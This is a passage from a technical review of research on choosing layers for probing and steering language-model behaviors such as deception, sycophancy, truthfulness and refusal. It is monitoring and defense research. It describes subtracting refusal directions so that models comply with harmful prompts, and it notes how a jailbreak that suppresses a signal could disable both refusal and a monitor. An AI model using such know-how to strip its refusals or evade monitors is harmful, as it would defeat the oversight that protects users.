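They average PD over honest dialogues, over deceptive dialogues, and over honest dialogues whose activations they have steered towards deception. Then

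NIE = (PD_steered − PD_honest) / (PD_deceptive − PD_honest)

Suppose PD averages −0.8 for honest dialogues, 0.2 for deceptive ones and −0.3 for honest ones under steering. The NIE is 0.5 / 1.0, or 0.5, so steering moved the model's judgment halfway from honest to deceptive. An NIE of 0 means steering had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model judged the steered honest dialogues to be as deceptive as the dialogues that were actually deceptive. Strong steering can take the NIE above 1.

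Bajwa and Poesio measured the NIE for each layer separately, using a vector just long enough to move the average honest activation onto the average deceptive one. The effect was spread over neighboring layers, so they chose the five consecutive layers with the highest total NIE and steered them together.

For deception, the best detection layer, 12, lies inside the steering block of layers 11 to 15. This agreement depends partly on the tie-breaking rule, because AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. For the other two behaviors, the best detection layer came after the steering block, by ten layers for high-stakes awareness and nine for sycophancy.

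Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex behaviors are detected best in later layers. Their deception probe read a median of six tokens from a simple factual statement, while their high-stakes probe read a median of 58 tokens describing a whole situation. To recognize sycophancy, the model had to combine the assistant's reply with the truth of the user's claim, because some honest replies also agreed with the user. Their explanation is plausible, but three behaviors, each tested on a different dataset, aren't enough to establish it.

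The best blocks for steering may be early partly because of how the NIE was measured. Bajwa and Poesio steered only the tokens of the dialogue, not the question after it. The model answers at the last token, so attention has to carry information from the dialogue to that point. After that, changing the dialogue's activations in later layers can't affect the answer. An intervention that also steers the tokens the model is writing does not have this limit. Layers 6 to 10 may therefore be the best place to change how the model judges a text it has read, but not necessarily the best place to change what it writes.

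Their second test makes this concern more serious. They removed the assistant's last reply, had the model write its own under steering, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 1 to 10. On data unlike the training set, the replies mostly changed very little:

- In real conversations, the strongest push towards high-stakes awareness gave an NIE of 1.34, yet the rating of the model's own replies rose only from 1.7 to 2.4.
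- In role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, the strongest push towards deception gave an NIE of 0.35, and the rating stayed at 6.7.

There were two exceptions. On prompts like those in the training set, the strongest push towards high-stakes awareness raised the rating from 4.1 to 7.5. For sycophancy on new arithmetic questions, a push of normal strength raised the rating from about 1 to 9.4. But at that setting the NIE was −0.92, so the model became less inclined to judge a dialogue sycophantic. The coherence of its replies also fell to 4.2 out of 10, and it fell to 1.0 at double strength.

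So the steering changed the model's assessment of a transcript much more than it changed the model's own writing. Bajwa and Poesio tested the effect on writing only at the blocks they had selected using the NIE. If they had selected blocks using the ratings of written replies, they might have found different layers and a smaller or larger gap between detection and steering.

Bajwa and Poesio also steered only examples that lacked the target behavior, so they tested whether positive pushes could induce deception or sycophancy, but not whether negative pushes could suppress them. The negative pushes had no consistent effect on these examples. A safety team would more often need to suppress a behavior, and they note that suppression requires its own evaluation because the results may not match those for inducing a behavior.

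The detection layer was chosen using only the training data, so it may not be the best one for new data. On new data, the best probe's AUROC at that layer fell from 1.000 to 0.722 for deception, from 0.996 to 0.774 for high-stakes awareness and from 0.976 to 0.879 for sycophancy. The choice also assumes a difference-of-means probe, but logistic regression detected deception and high-stakes awareness better on new data.

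### Truthfulness and sentiment

Sadeghi and Becker also steered their three models at each of the ten depths where they tested detection, one layer at a time. They steered along a difference-of-means direction, with a strength in fixed proportion to the activation's norm. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the increase in the true answer's lead over the most likely false answer, and the effect on sentiment as the shift in odds from negative words to positive ones.

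Truthfulness was easy to detect in many layers but could be steered in only a few. In Llama-3.1-8B, the steering effect fell from 0.455 at layer 10 to 0.333 at layer 14, 0.065 at layer 20 and 0.011 at layer 28, while detection hardly changed across those layers. For sentiment, the steering effect instead rose until about the middle of Llama and then stayed high, and in Qwen it was still rising at the last depth tested.

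One likely reason is that the researchers measured sentiment by counting positive words, and a vector added near the end of the network can raise the scores of those words almost directly. Raising the scores of a fixed list of words would not make answers true, because the true answer depends on the question.

These measurements also show how much using one layer for both detection and steering reduces performance. The table gives the share of the best steering effect that remains when steering at the best detection layer, and the AUROC lost when detecting at the best steering layer.

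| Property and model | Best detection layer | Best steering layer | Steering effect kept | AUROC lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 10 | 73% | 0.014 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 14 | 94% | 0.005 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma-3-12B | 24 | 21 | 68% | 0.003 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 28 | 75% | 0.016 |
| Sentiment, Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 28 | 77% | 0.012 |
| Sentiment, Gemma-3-12B | 21 | 24 | 76% | 0.001 |

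In five of the six cases, steering at the best detection layer loses roughly a quarter to a third of the effect. Detecting at the best steering layer barely reduces performance on familiar data. Both losses are probably slightly exaggerated because the best layers were chosen using the same measurements. A poor choice of layer still harms steering much more than detection, though the losses are far smaller than a factor of 26.

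The comparison across layers is not perfectly even, because the same proportionate push had larger side effects in later layers. Sadeghi and Becker measured side effects by how much steering changed the model's predictions on neutral text. When they steered truthfulness in Llama, this measure rose from 0.0004 at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. This makes the decline in truthfulness steering more convincing, because steering late layers disturbed the model more and still achieved less. If side effects grew in the same way for sentiment, some of the advantage of steering it in late layers may come from disturbing the model more overall.

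The main experiment held the layer fixed, at a relative depth of 0.44, and varied the direction. Even within that one layer, the best direction for detection was not always the best for steering. For truthfulness, the best detection direction moved the models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as the difference of means did, at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means.

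If steering with a probe's weights has no effect, the cause may be the direction rather than the layer, which makes layers harder to compare. *Stories in Space* steered with probe weights, so its single-layer failure could also be due to the direction.

### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over many rounds, working on all positions at once. Zhou and colleagues compared two small diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD, which have the same 12-layer architecture and training data. They differ mainly in their training objective. MDLM learned to restore hidden tokens (an "absorbing" loss), while SEDD learned to estimate ratios between probabilities (a "score-entropy" loss). Of the five studies, this comparison comes closest to a controlled experiment on why the best layers for detection and intervention differ.

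Sentiment probes were trained at each layer, and groups of three layers were then steered. In MDLM, the effect of steering fell steadily with depth, measured as the difference in the share of positive texts between the strongest steering towards positive sentiment and the strongest steering away from it.

| MDLM layers steered | Detection accuracy in these layers | Steering swing |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | 82.7–84.0% | 74.2 points |
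| 7–9 | 84.0–84.7% | 70.3 points |
| 8–10 | 84.0–84.7% | 62.1 points |
| 9–11 | 84.0–84.4% | 59.8 points |

Zhou and colleagues call this a "stark" separation, which seems too strong. Detection accuracy varied by only two percentage points across these layers, and steering the deepest group still produced four fifths of the best swing. They did not report results for steering before layer 5, so the best layers for steering could be even earlier.

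In SEDD, detection and steering both worked better in later layers. Steering layers 8 to 10 produced a swing of 90.8 points, compared with 38.8 for layers 5 to 7. Detection accuracy rose from 78.6 percent at layer 5 to 83.2 percent at layer 11, the last layer. These results differ greatly from MDLM's, and architecture can't explain the difference because the two models share it.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training objective determines whether the best layers for detection and steering differ. Their two larger models cast doubt on this, because both were trained with the same kind of loss as MDLM and should show the same difference, but neither clearly does. In Dream, which has 28 layers, probes detected sentiment best at layer 17 and topic best at layer 23, and those layers also did best in the steering comparisons. In LLaDA, which has 32 layers, steering worked best at layer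 26, where sentiment detection was 98.0 percent accurate, close to the peak of 98.1 percent at layer 23.

The paper counts LLaDA as a mild case of separation, but only because the individual features most closely tied to an attribute were at layer 14, which is a different measure from probe accuracy. By probe accuracy, only one of the three models with an absorbing loss shows a separation. The objective may well have caused the difference between MDLM and SEDD, but with one trained model of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance variation in training.

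### Speech models

Bourrel and colleagues wanted to reduce the extra errors that speech recognition makes for some groups of speakers. They probed every layer of three 24-layer speech encoders for the speaker's sex, age and accent. They then shifted the activations of a group with more errors towards those of a group with fewer, and counted the transcription errors.

The relationship between detection and steering depended on the model and the attribute. For the speaker's sex in Whisper, detection peaked at layer 9 and steering at layer 23, and the rank correlation between the two across layers was 0.004. For age in HuBERT, detection peaked at layer 13 and steering at layer 12, and the correlation was 0.64. It was also positive, at 0.51, in a second collection of recordings.

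The best detection layer also depended on what the probe had to tell apart. In HuBERT, a probe that sorted speakers into five age groups did best at layer 8, while one that only distinguished teenagers from people in their forties did best at layer 13.

The steering peaks in this study deserve little weight because the effects are so small that chance can easily determine which layer looks best. Bourrel and colleagues searched many combinations of layers, strengths and directions, then retested 22 of them, most of which had looked promising. None lowered the error rate by as much as 0.7 percentage points, and only nine had intervals that excluded zero.

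Detection and steering had different targets here. The probe identified the speaker's group, but the researchers judged steering by the accuracy of the transcript, so there is no strong reason to expect the same layer to be best for both. In one test on a third model, Wav2Vec2, steering men's recordings towards women's at layer 4 raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8 to 99.9 percent. But the shift had almost disappeared by the final layer, and the transcripts contained slightly more errors than before.

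### Where the layers coincide

In several cases, the same layer would work for both detection and intervention: deception in Llama, sentiment and topic in Dream, age in HuBERT and, nearly, truthfulness in Qwen3.5-9B. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another case in Gemma-3-12B, where steering concepts such as superiority had a robust effect from layer 23 of 48 onwards, in the same region where the model represented those concepts most clearly.

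This kind of agreement is weak evidence when detection is nearly perfect across half of the network, because almost any steering layer in that half will be close to a good detection layer. For deception in Llama, for example, any steering block between layers 11 and 20 would have counted as a match. The correlation for age in HuBERT is better evidence because it uses all the layers, not only the peaks.

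A model also has no single steering layer that suits every property. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best steering layers were 6 to 10 for high-stakes awareness and sycophancy, 10 for truthfulness, 11 to 15 for deception and 28 for sentiment. All of these lie outside the band of 0.48 to 0.74 relative depth that Wang and colleagues propose as a guide for every architecture. Part of the spread must come from differences in how studies measure steering effects, which is a reason not to apply one study's layer number in another.

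The order of the two layers also varies. Detection peaked later than steering for high-stakes awareness, sycophancy and truthfulness, but earlier for sentiment in all three chat models. The evidence for the safety-relevant properties therefore leans towards steering at a layer before the detection layer, but most of it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model, and for two of the behaviors it relies on a measure that may favor early layers. The gap also varied widely. For the speaker's sex in Whisper, detection peaked 58% of the network's depth before steering, while for high-stakes awareness in Llama it peaked about 38% of the depth after the middle of the steering block. An engineer therefore can't find the best steering layer by counting back a fixed number of layers from the best probe.

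## Why can a layer reveal a behavior without controlling it?

A signal can stay readable in the residual stream after the model has finished using it, and changing it at that point has no effect on the output. A toy model with two numbers shows how this happens. The number x stands for how harmful a request is, and y for the model's tendency to refuse. At first y is zero, and then one layer sets it:

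y = 2·max(0, x − 0.5)

If x is 0.5 or less, y stays at zero. No other layer changes either number, and the model refuses if y ends above 0.5.

A request with x = 0.6 gives y = 0.2, so the model answers it. The table shows how four choices an engineer could make would affect this request.

| Change | Final x | Final y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.2 | Answers |
| Add 0.3 to x before the layer | 0.9 | 0.8 | Refuses |
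| Add 0.3 to x after the layer | 0.9 | 0.2 | Answers |
| Add 0.6 to y after the layer | 0.6 | 0.8 | Refuses |

A probe can read x equally well before and after the layer, but steering x works only before it, because nothing after the layer uses x. Steering y still works after the layer. An intervention can therefore fail because it is in the wrong place or follows the wrong direction. It can also be too small. If x starts at 0.1, adding 0.3 before the layer raises it only to 0.4, and y stays at zero.

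In a real network, many layers may use the same signal, and nobody knows in advance which direction corresponds to y. A failed intervention doesn't by itself show whether other layers were also using the signal or the chosen direction was wrong.

### Timing

One explanation is that a model first forms a representation and later turns it into a choice of words, so steering works best between the two. Wang and colleagues looked for this sequence in Qwen2.5-Omni by using the logit lens to track the word for an emotion through the model's 28 layers, with 30 prompts for each of three emotions. The word typically ranked around ten-thousandth in the vocabulary up to layer 22, then jumped to first or second at layer 23.

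They compared this with the layer where steering had its largest effect, layer 19, and the layer where the probe reached 95 percent of its best accuracy, layer 20. They conclude that steering works while the representation is stable but the output word is not yet determined. The probe was most accurate at layer 27, after the word is determined, which would explain why steering there had no effect.

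The order of the first two landmarks is uncertain. Layer 19 combines the sweep's two peaks, at layers 18 and 20, so steering may peak before the probe levels off or at the same layer. Wang and colleagues predicted before the experiment that steering would peak within four layers of the word choice. That prediction just holds if the peak is at layer 19, but would fail if it is at layer 18.

The results on sentiment are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Sadeghi and Becker got their strongest effect on sentiment in Llama and Qwen at the deepest point they tested. Although a push near the end of the network can't change what earlier layers have computed, it can always change the next word if it is large enough and points toward the right words, as adding to y does in the toy model.

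Wang and colleagues turned their explanation into a formula with two factors:

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, P(L) − θ) · max(0, L_max − L − τ)

P(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L, and L_max is the number of the last layer. The first factor is zero until the accuracy passes a threshold θ, so a layer can have a nonzero score only if the model already represents the emotion there. The second is zero unless more than τ layers remain to process the change. Suppose θ is 0.5, τ is 0 and the last layer is 27. Layer 20, with an accuracy of 0.55, would score 0.05 · 7 = 0.35, while layer 25, with an accuracy of 0.56, would score 0.06 · 2 = 0.12.

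| Model | θ | τ | Predicted steering peak | Measured steering peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.54 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.24 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

The two successes are weak evidence because Wang and colleagues fitted both thresholds separately to each model, giving the formula two adjustable numbers to match a single layer. In Qwen, the fitted θ is only about two percentage points below the probe's best accuracy, so the first factor stays at zero until roughly the layer where accuracy levels off, which nearly fixes the formula's choice of layer in advance.

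The formula can never place the steering peak after the detection peak, because accuracy is lower and fewer layers remain beyond the detection peak. In MiniCPM, steering peaked nine layers after detection, so the formula could not have predicted the steering peak with any choice of thresholds. It fails for the same reason on sentiment in all three chat models that Sadeghi and Becker tested.

Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor, a minimum depth that differs by model, below which steering has no effect. That may be right, but MiniCPM barely responded to steering at all, so it's not clear that its peak at layer 19 needs an explanation.

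### Alignment with the output

Billa proposes that steering works at layers where a property is already aligned with the model's output. His Linear Accessibility Profile measures three things at each layer. The main one is logit lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first. The others are the gap between this accuracy and a trained nonlinear probe's, and how strongly the output scores respond to a small random perturbation.

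To test the idea, Billa picked one answer in each of his five families of prompts, such as "November" for sequences. He subtracted the average activation for prompts with other answers from the average for prompts with that answer. He then added the difference to the other prompts' activations, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the chosen answer rose.

A trained linear probe distinguished the two groups with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, yet steering the early layers had no effect. For sequences, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the answer's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer, which the logit lens correctly identified. The probe was a better guide for arithmetic, where steering at its most accurate layer raised the probability by 0.113, compared with 0.130 at the best layer.

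Billa's reasoning starts from the end of the network. Let C stand for the final rescaling step followed by the output matrix. If C is roughly linear, then adding a vector d to an activation h gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

The push raises a token's probability if C(d) gives that token a high score. One exception among Billa's concepts, odd and even numbers, supports this account. The logit lens was 27 percent accurate for this concept at its best layer, but steering toward "odd" did almost nothing. When Billa applied C to the steering vector itself, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd".

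The formula ignores how later layers process the push. This matters little near the end of the network but a great deal in earlier layers. In the toy model, the output depends only on y, so C assigns no effect to a change in x, and the formula predicts that steering x fails everywhere. Yet steering x before the layer produces a refusal. High logit lens accuracy is a reason to expect steering to work, but low accuracy doesn't rule out an effect that passes through later layers.

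The correlations between logit lens accuracy and the steering effect are high, though some of them shrink under closer inspection.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Across layers, within each of five families in Gemma-2-2B | 0.72 to 0.87 |
| Across all layers and families in Gemma-2-2B | 0.78 |
| The same, with depth held constant | 0.51 |
| Across 23 or 24 two-way concepts, in each of five models | 0.86 to 0.91 |
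| The same, only for concepts with accuracy above 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.93 |

(The figure with depth held constant is an ordinary correlation, and the others are rank correlations.)

Logit lens accuracy and steering effect both rise with depth, which explains part of their correlation across layers. Many concepts are near zero on both, and these alone produce a strong correlation across concepts. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but stays above 0.8 in the other three models. So logit lens accuracy seems to help identify which concepts an engineer can steer, at least for answers like these.

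All the answers in these experiments were single tokens, because the logit lens scores one token at a time. For longer answers, Billa suggests scoring the first token or combining the scores from each step of the text, but he did not test either systematically.

Billa ran a small test on refusal in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, using 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. In the examples he gives, subtracting the refusal direction at layer 13 made the model comply, while subtracting it at layer 0 changed nothing. Across the layers he steered, the effect had a correlation of 0.945 with how well the refusal direction separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. That correlation did not involve the accuracy of the logit lens, so the test is not evidence that the logit lens can find the right layer for refusal. Separability was useless for choosing a layer on some of the factual prompts.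 It may have tracked the effect closely here only because both increased with depth, but Billa steered at eight layers, which is too few to tell.

### Why some experiments favor late layers

Billa found that steering worked best at layers 22 to 24 of 26 for his factual prompts, and that steering at the middle layer had almost no effect in any family. Most experiments on refusal and honesty instead point to the middle of the network or earlier. The studies measured different outcomes and scaled their steering vectors differently, and either difference can change which layer works best.

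| Experiment | Measured effect | Length of the push | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa, facts | Probability of one next token | Natural length of the difference vector | Late |
| Sadeghi and Becker, sentiment | Odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones | Fixed share of the activation's length | Middle to late |
| Sadeghi and Becker, truthfulness | Lead of the true answer over the likeliest false one | Fixed share of the activation's length | Just before the middle |
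| Wang and colleagues, emotion | Emotion in up to 80 tokens of new text | Fixed share of the activation's length | Middle or somewhat later |

The two experiments by Sadeghi and Becker are the most useful comparison because they used the same models and steering method. Late steering changed sentiment but not truthfulness, probably because it could directly raise the scores of the listed sentiment words. Billa's measure, the probability of one fixed word, can be raised in the same way. Truthfulness has no fixed word list, so the model presumably needs some of the layers after the steered one to work out the answer.

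Late steering mostly didn't work for refusals in Sarvam-30B, even along the direction that separated them from compliant answers. One might expect it to work for them as well, because refusals tend to begin with stock phrases. The toy model is too simple in this respect, since steering along a late direction can fail to change the decision even when that direction tracks it closely.

The length of the vector also matters. Billa added each difference vector at its natural length, so a concept whose two groups barely differed got only a weak push. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector for natural and artificial things was 2.4 long and had no effect, while the vector for continents was 112.5 long and raised the answer's probability by 0.198. Some concepts may have seemed impossible to steer because the push was too weak.

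Billa's figures allow a partial correction, because he also measured how much each vector disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts, and this disturbance depended almost entirely on the vector's length. When he divided the steering effect by the disturbance, its correlation with logit lens accuracy fell to between 0.63 and 0.65 in the three models he tested, which is still a clear relationship.

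Length could bias the comparison between layers in the same way, since activations are often longer in later layers and the differences between them may be too. But length is unlikely to be the full explanation. Billa found that adding a random vector of a given length changed the output most at the layers where steering worked worst. A short vector in an early layer can therefore change the output a lot without having the intended effect.

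To settle this, someone would have to repeat the factual experiments with pushes that cause equal side effects at every layer. Until then, Billa's results are a good reason to steer at late layers when the aim is a particular next word, but not when the aim is to change refusal or honesty.

### The direction that detects and the direction that controls

In the toy model, the direction for reading harm is perpendicular to the direction for refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) measured the corresponding angle in real models. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real ones. From layer 5 of 26 onward, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The model still made up answers to about 70 percent of the questions about invented things.

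Both directions came from the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The detecting direction was the average row for five cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for five confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusal direction was the average row for four words such as "cannot" minus the average row for four such as "Yes". The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. Across four models from three families, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Unrelated directions in a space this large would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

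Galeone and colleagues treat this small positive value as a stable property of language models, but it may only reflect the overlap between their word lists. Both directions add the row for "I" and subtract the row for "The", and they use "It" with opposite signs. Each word has a weight of 1/5 in the first direction and 1/4 in the second, so the three shared words contribute 1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20 = 0.05. If the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, dividing by the lengths of the two directions would give 0.05 / (√0.4 · √0.5), or about 0.11, which is almost exactly the value for Gemma.

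They also built a second detecting direction from activations, as a difference of means, which avoids the word lists. Its cosine similarity was −0.06 to the refusal direction and only 0.11 to the first detecting direction, although both detecting directions separated real things from invented ones almost perfectly. Many directions detect the property, and they can be nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single detecting direction whose angle to the refusal direction an engineer could measure.

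Adding the two directions also had opposite effects. The difference of means made the model refuse less often, so it invented more answers. The direction from the word lists, added at layers 20 to 25, cut invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent, despite the 83-degree angle. Calling that result "failed control" is a little too strong.

The paper's example of successful control concerns formatting. Gemma normally surrounds JSON data with code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output row for the marker from the output row for an opening brace. The resulting direction detected which format the model was about to use, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers every time. None of 100 random directions did so.

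Galeone and colleagues concluded that a small angle between the detecting and controlling directions does not make a behavior easy to steer. The angle for formatting was zero only because they used the same vector to detect and control it. When they built a detecting direction for formatting from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction. The angle was about the same for invented things, yet they could steer formatting completely and responses about invented things only in part. The angle didn't predict how models behaved without steering either. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar angle to Gemma's but refused every question about invented things.

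A proposed alternative is to test whether the direction that controls a behavior can also detect it. The formatting direction could, with an AUROC of about 1, but the refusal direction separated real from invented things with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The test is reasonable to try, but results from two behaviors can't show that it works in general.

The toy model suggests that the angle between two directions is uninformative because it does not show what later layers will do. The directions for x and y are perpendicular both before and after the layer that connects them, but steering x works only before it. Depth may also matter in the Gemma experiments, which steered with the word-list direction in the last quarter of the network. The probe was already perfect at layer 5, and steering soon after that might have reached layers that still used the signal.

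Galeone and colleagues tried to make the detecting direction control refusals as well by rotating it 15 degrees toward refusal. On a harder set of questions, with plausible names and dates, refusals rose from 13 to 60 percent, with one false refusal among 55 questions about real things. They didn't test the original direction on that set. In a smaller test with 20 invented things, the original direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one produced 18, so the rotation may have contributed very little.

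### Why a good detector can be a poor push

Sadeghi and Becker explain more clearly how the detection and steering directions differ within a layer. A detector should exclude any feature that varies a lot among examples of the same class, because such a feature is unreliable. But a steering vector must include that feature if its average differs between the classes, because moving an example from one class to the other means changing that feature too.

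They compared a whole range of directions given by

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the features within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. As λ gets smaller, w gives less weight to features that vary a lot within a class.

Suppose the class averages differ by (2, 1), and the two features vary independently within each class, with variances of 4 and 0.25. With λ = 0, w is (2/4, 1/0.25), or (0.5, 4). This detector relies almost entirely on the second feature, even though the classes differ more on the first. Its direction is about 56 degrees from the difference of means. Setting λ to the average variance, 2.125, reduces the angle to about 26 degrees.

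In all three of their models, detection worked best when λ was near the average variance, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means itself gave AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with λ at least 10 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the difference of means didn't steer toward the truth at all. Moving an intervention to another depth therefore won't remove the mismatch between detection and steering.

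For sentiment, the best detector seemed to steer about as well as the difference of means, but this result depended on the texts used. The main experiment applied the probe to long extracts from reviews but tested steering on short prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same short prompts for both, a direction close to the best detector had only 22 to 54 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means.

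In this study, angles did help predict steering. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the part of a push that lies along the difference of means has any effect. With an adjustment for side effects, this rule reproduced the shape of the steering curve in all six combinations of model and property, with correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The angle was informative because they had already measured how well the difference of means steered at that layer. Without that measurement, they would have had no known effect to scale by the angle.

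### Where the direction comes from

Researchers who compare layers usually estimate a new direction at each one. A layer can do badly either because it is a poor place to intervene or because the direction estimated there is poor, and an ordinary layer sweep doesn't distinguish these causes. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried to separate them within a layer.

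One of their models was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention. Like other language models, it adds each layer's output to the residual stream. Bosco and Srinivasan estimated one refusal direction from this output before it was added, and another from the stream, which also contains everything that earlier layers have added. They did the same in Mistral-7B, using the output of attention. They then steered both models toward refusal with vectors of equal length and counted harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. Without steering, both models gave harmful answers to 98 percent of the prompts.

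| Source of the direction | Place of the push | Harmful answers, Falcon-Mamba-7B | Harmful answers, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Stream | 6% | 23% |
| Stream | Stream | 100% | 48% |

In the last row, the push made the models' text break down, and the automatic judge could count broken text as a harmful answer, so the row doesn't mean that the models became more helpful to attackers. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the source of the direction matters, rather than the place of the push.

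The second half of that conclusion follows largely from arithmetic. If h is the stream before a layer, b is the layer's output and d is the push, then

h + (b + d) = (h + b) + d

Falcon-Mamba has one block in each layer, so adding d to the block's output has the same effect as adding it to the stream immediately afterward, and the two rates had to match. In Mistral, the MLP comes after attention, so adding d to the attention output also changes what the MLP computes. The rates there were 15 and 23 percent, but with 100 prompts each, chance could explain the difference.

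This result is weak evidence against explanations based on depth, because it comes from comparing two points in the same layer and so can't show that layers 5 and 25 are interchangeable. The effect of the direction's source is a bigger problem for those explanations, because a weak result at some layer might improve with a better direction.

The sweep by Sadeghi and Becker suggests that a poor choice of direction explains part of the decline in steering at later layers, but leaves a large part unexplained. At layer 20 of Llama, the best of six directions steered truthfulness about 1.7 times as well as the difference of means, but it still had only about a quarter of the effect that the difference of means had at layer 10. In Qwen, the best direction at layer 20 worked 2.4 times as well as the difference of means, which brought it to about half of the effect at the best layer. A cleaner experiment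 would take a direction from each layer and apply it at every other layer, with side effects held equal.

Directions from the stream can also control behavior. The refusal directions that Arditi and colleagues used successfully in 13 chat models came from the stream. Bosco and Srinivasan also found a narrow range of weaker pushes at which the direction from the stream worked without ruining the text. The advantage of the fresh output may be partly that it works across a wider range of strengths.

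### Necessity tests

Falcon-Mamba also contains a signal that is easy to read but doesn't control refusal. This signal is the step size, which sets how much the current token changes the running state in each layer. A probe on the step sizes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.95, on prompts worded so similarly that a probe of surface features scored 0.54. But when Bosco and Srinivasan held the step size constant, the model refused as before. When they instead removed the refusal direction, the model answered 41.5 percent of harmful prompts, up from 10.5 percent.

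Both experiments test whether a signal is necessary for a behavior by removing the signal and checking whether the behavior changes. For a probe, researchers remove its direction from the activations. Steering can't substitute for this test, because steering strongly along a direction can change the behavior even if the model never normally uses that direction.

Like the effect of steering, the effect of removing a signal depends on the layer where it is done. In the toy model, a request with x = 0.9 leads to a refusal. The model answers if we set x to zero before the layer, but still refuses if we do so afterward. Galeone and colleagues found that removing the direction they used for detection barely changed Gemma's next-word predictions, but they were studying the final step from activations to words. Their result shows that the output matrix makes little use of the signal, but not whether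 earlier layers use it.

A negative result is also hard to interpret for other reasons. If several directions carry the same information, removing one leaves the others, and later layers may rebuild what was removed. The probe's direction may also mix the property with something incidental. If harmful prompts in the training data are less formal than harmless ones, the difference between their mean activations will point partly toward informality. Removing that direction might delete mostly informality and leave the model's representation of harm largely intact.

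Positive results need controls as well, since removing any important direction can damage a model. Researchers should remove random directions for comparison and check that the model still handles ordinary text. They should also report the uncertainty in the measured effect, because a small drop in refusals on a few dozen prompts can easily occur by chance.

A monitor can be accurate even if the signal it reads fails a necessity test. In the toy model, x is still a reliable sign of harm after the layer, even though nothing uses it there. Whether passing the test is an advantage depends on what the monitor is for. If a model could not deceive without a certain signal, any change that hid the signal from a deception monitor would also stop the deception. But if a monitor for harmful requests reads the signal that refusal depends on, a jailbreak that suppressed that signal would disable both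 the refusal and the monitor. A monitor that read a signal that refusal didn't depend on might still flag the request.

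## How should layers be chosen for a new model, and is one enough?

Engineers should search for monitoring and intervention layers separately, because a layer that works well for detection may not work for steering. One layer may be enough for a monitor if its traffic closely resembles its training data. Monitors that combine several layers catch more harmful requests at low false alarm rates and do better on new kinds of data. Steering several layers can have a stronger effect, but it can also ruin the model's text.

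### Choosing a layer for a monitor

Probes are cheap to train, so there is little reason to guess. A sensible search has five steps:

1. Collect harmful and harmless examples from several sources, and set one source aside for a final test.
2. Leave out one of the remaining sources and train the same kind of probe at every layer on the rest.
3. Set each probe's threshold to the false alarm rate that the running system can tolerate, then measure how many harmful examples it catches in the source left out.
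4. Repeat this with each source left out in turn, and average the results for each layer.
5. Choose a layer inside a stretch where neighboring layers do about equally well, and test it once on the source set aside at the start.

The third step matters because AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared detectors of harmful prompts in nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the detectors had similar average AUROCs, 0.941 and 0.955, but at a false alarm rate of 3 percent, one caught 56 percent of harmful prompts and the other 64 percent.

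Measuring a low false alarm rate takes a lot of harmless data. At a rate of 0.1 percent, 1,000 harmless prompts produce one false alarm on average, which is far too few to set a threshold. Even 10,000 prompts produce only about ten, so the estimate could easily be off by a third.

Holding out whole collections when comparing layers guards against choosing a layer because its probe detects the style of a particular collection. When Sim and Park trained on six collections and tested on a seventh, the average AUROC of the best single-layer probe fell from 0.941 to 0.842. They chose that probe's layer using only the six training collections, so AUROC might fall less with a layer chosen for how well it transfers.

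Take an imaginary test of a 32-layer model, with 100 harmful prompts from a source that the probes have not seen:

| Layer | AUROC on familiar prompts | New harmful prompts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.978 | 52% |
| 11 | 0.981 | 65% |
| 12 | 0.983 | 54% |
| 15 | 0.988 | 61% |
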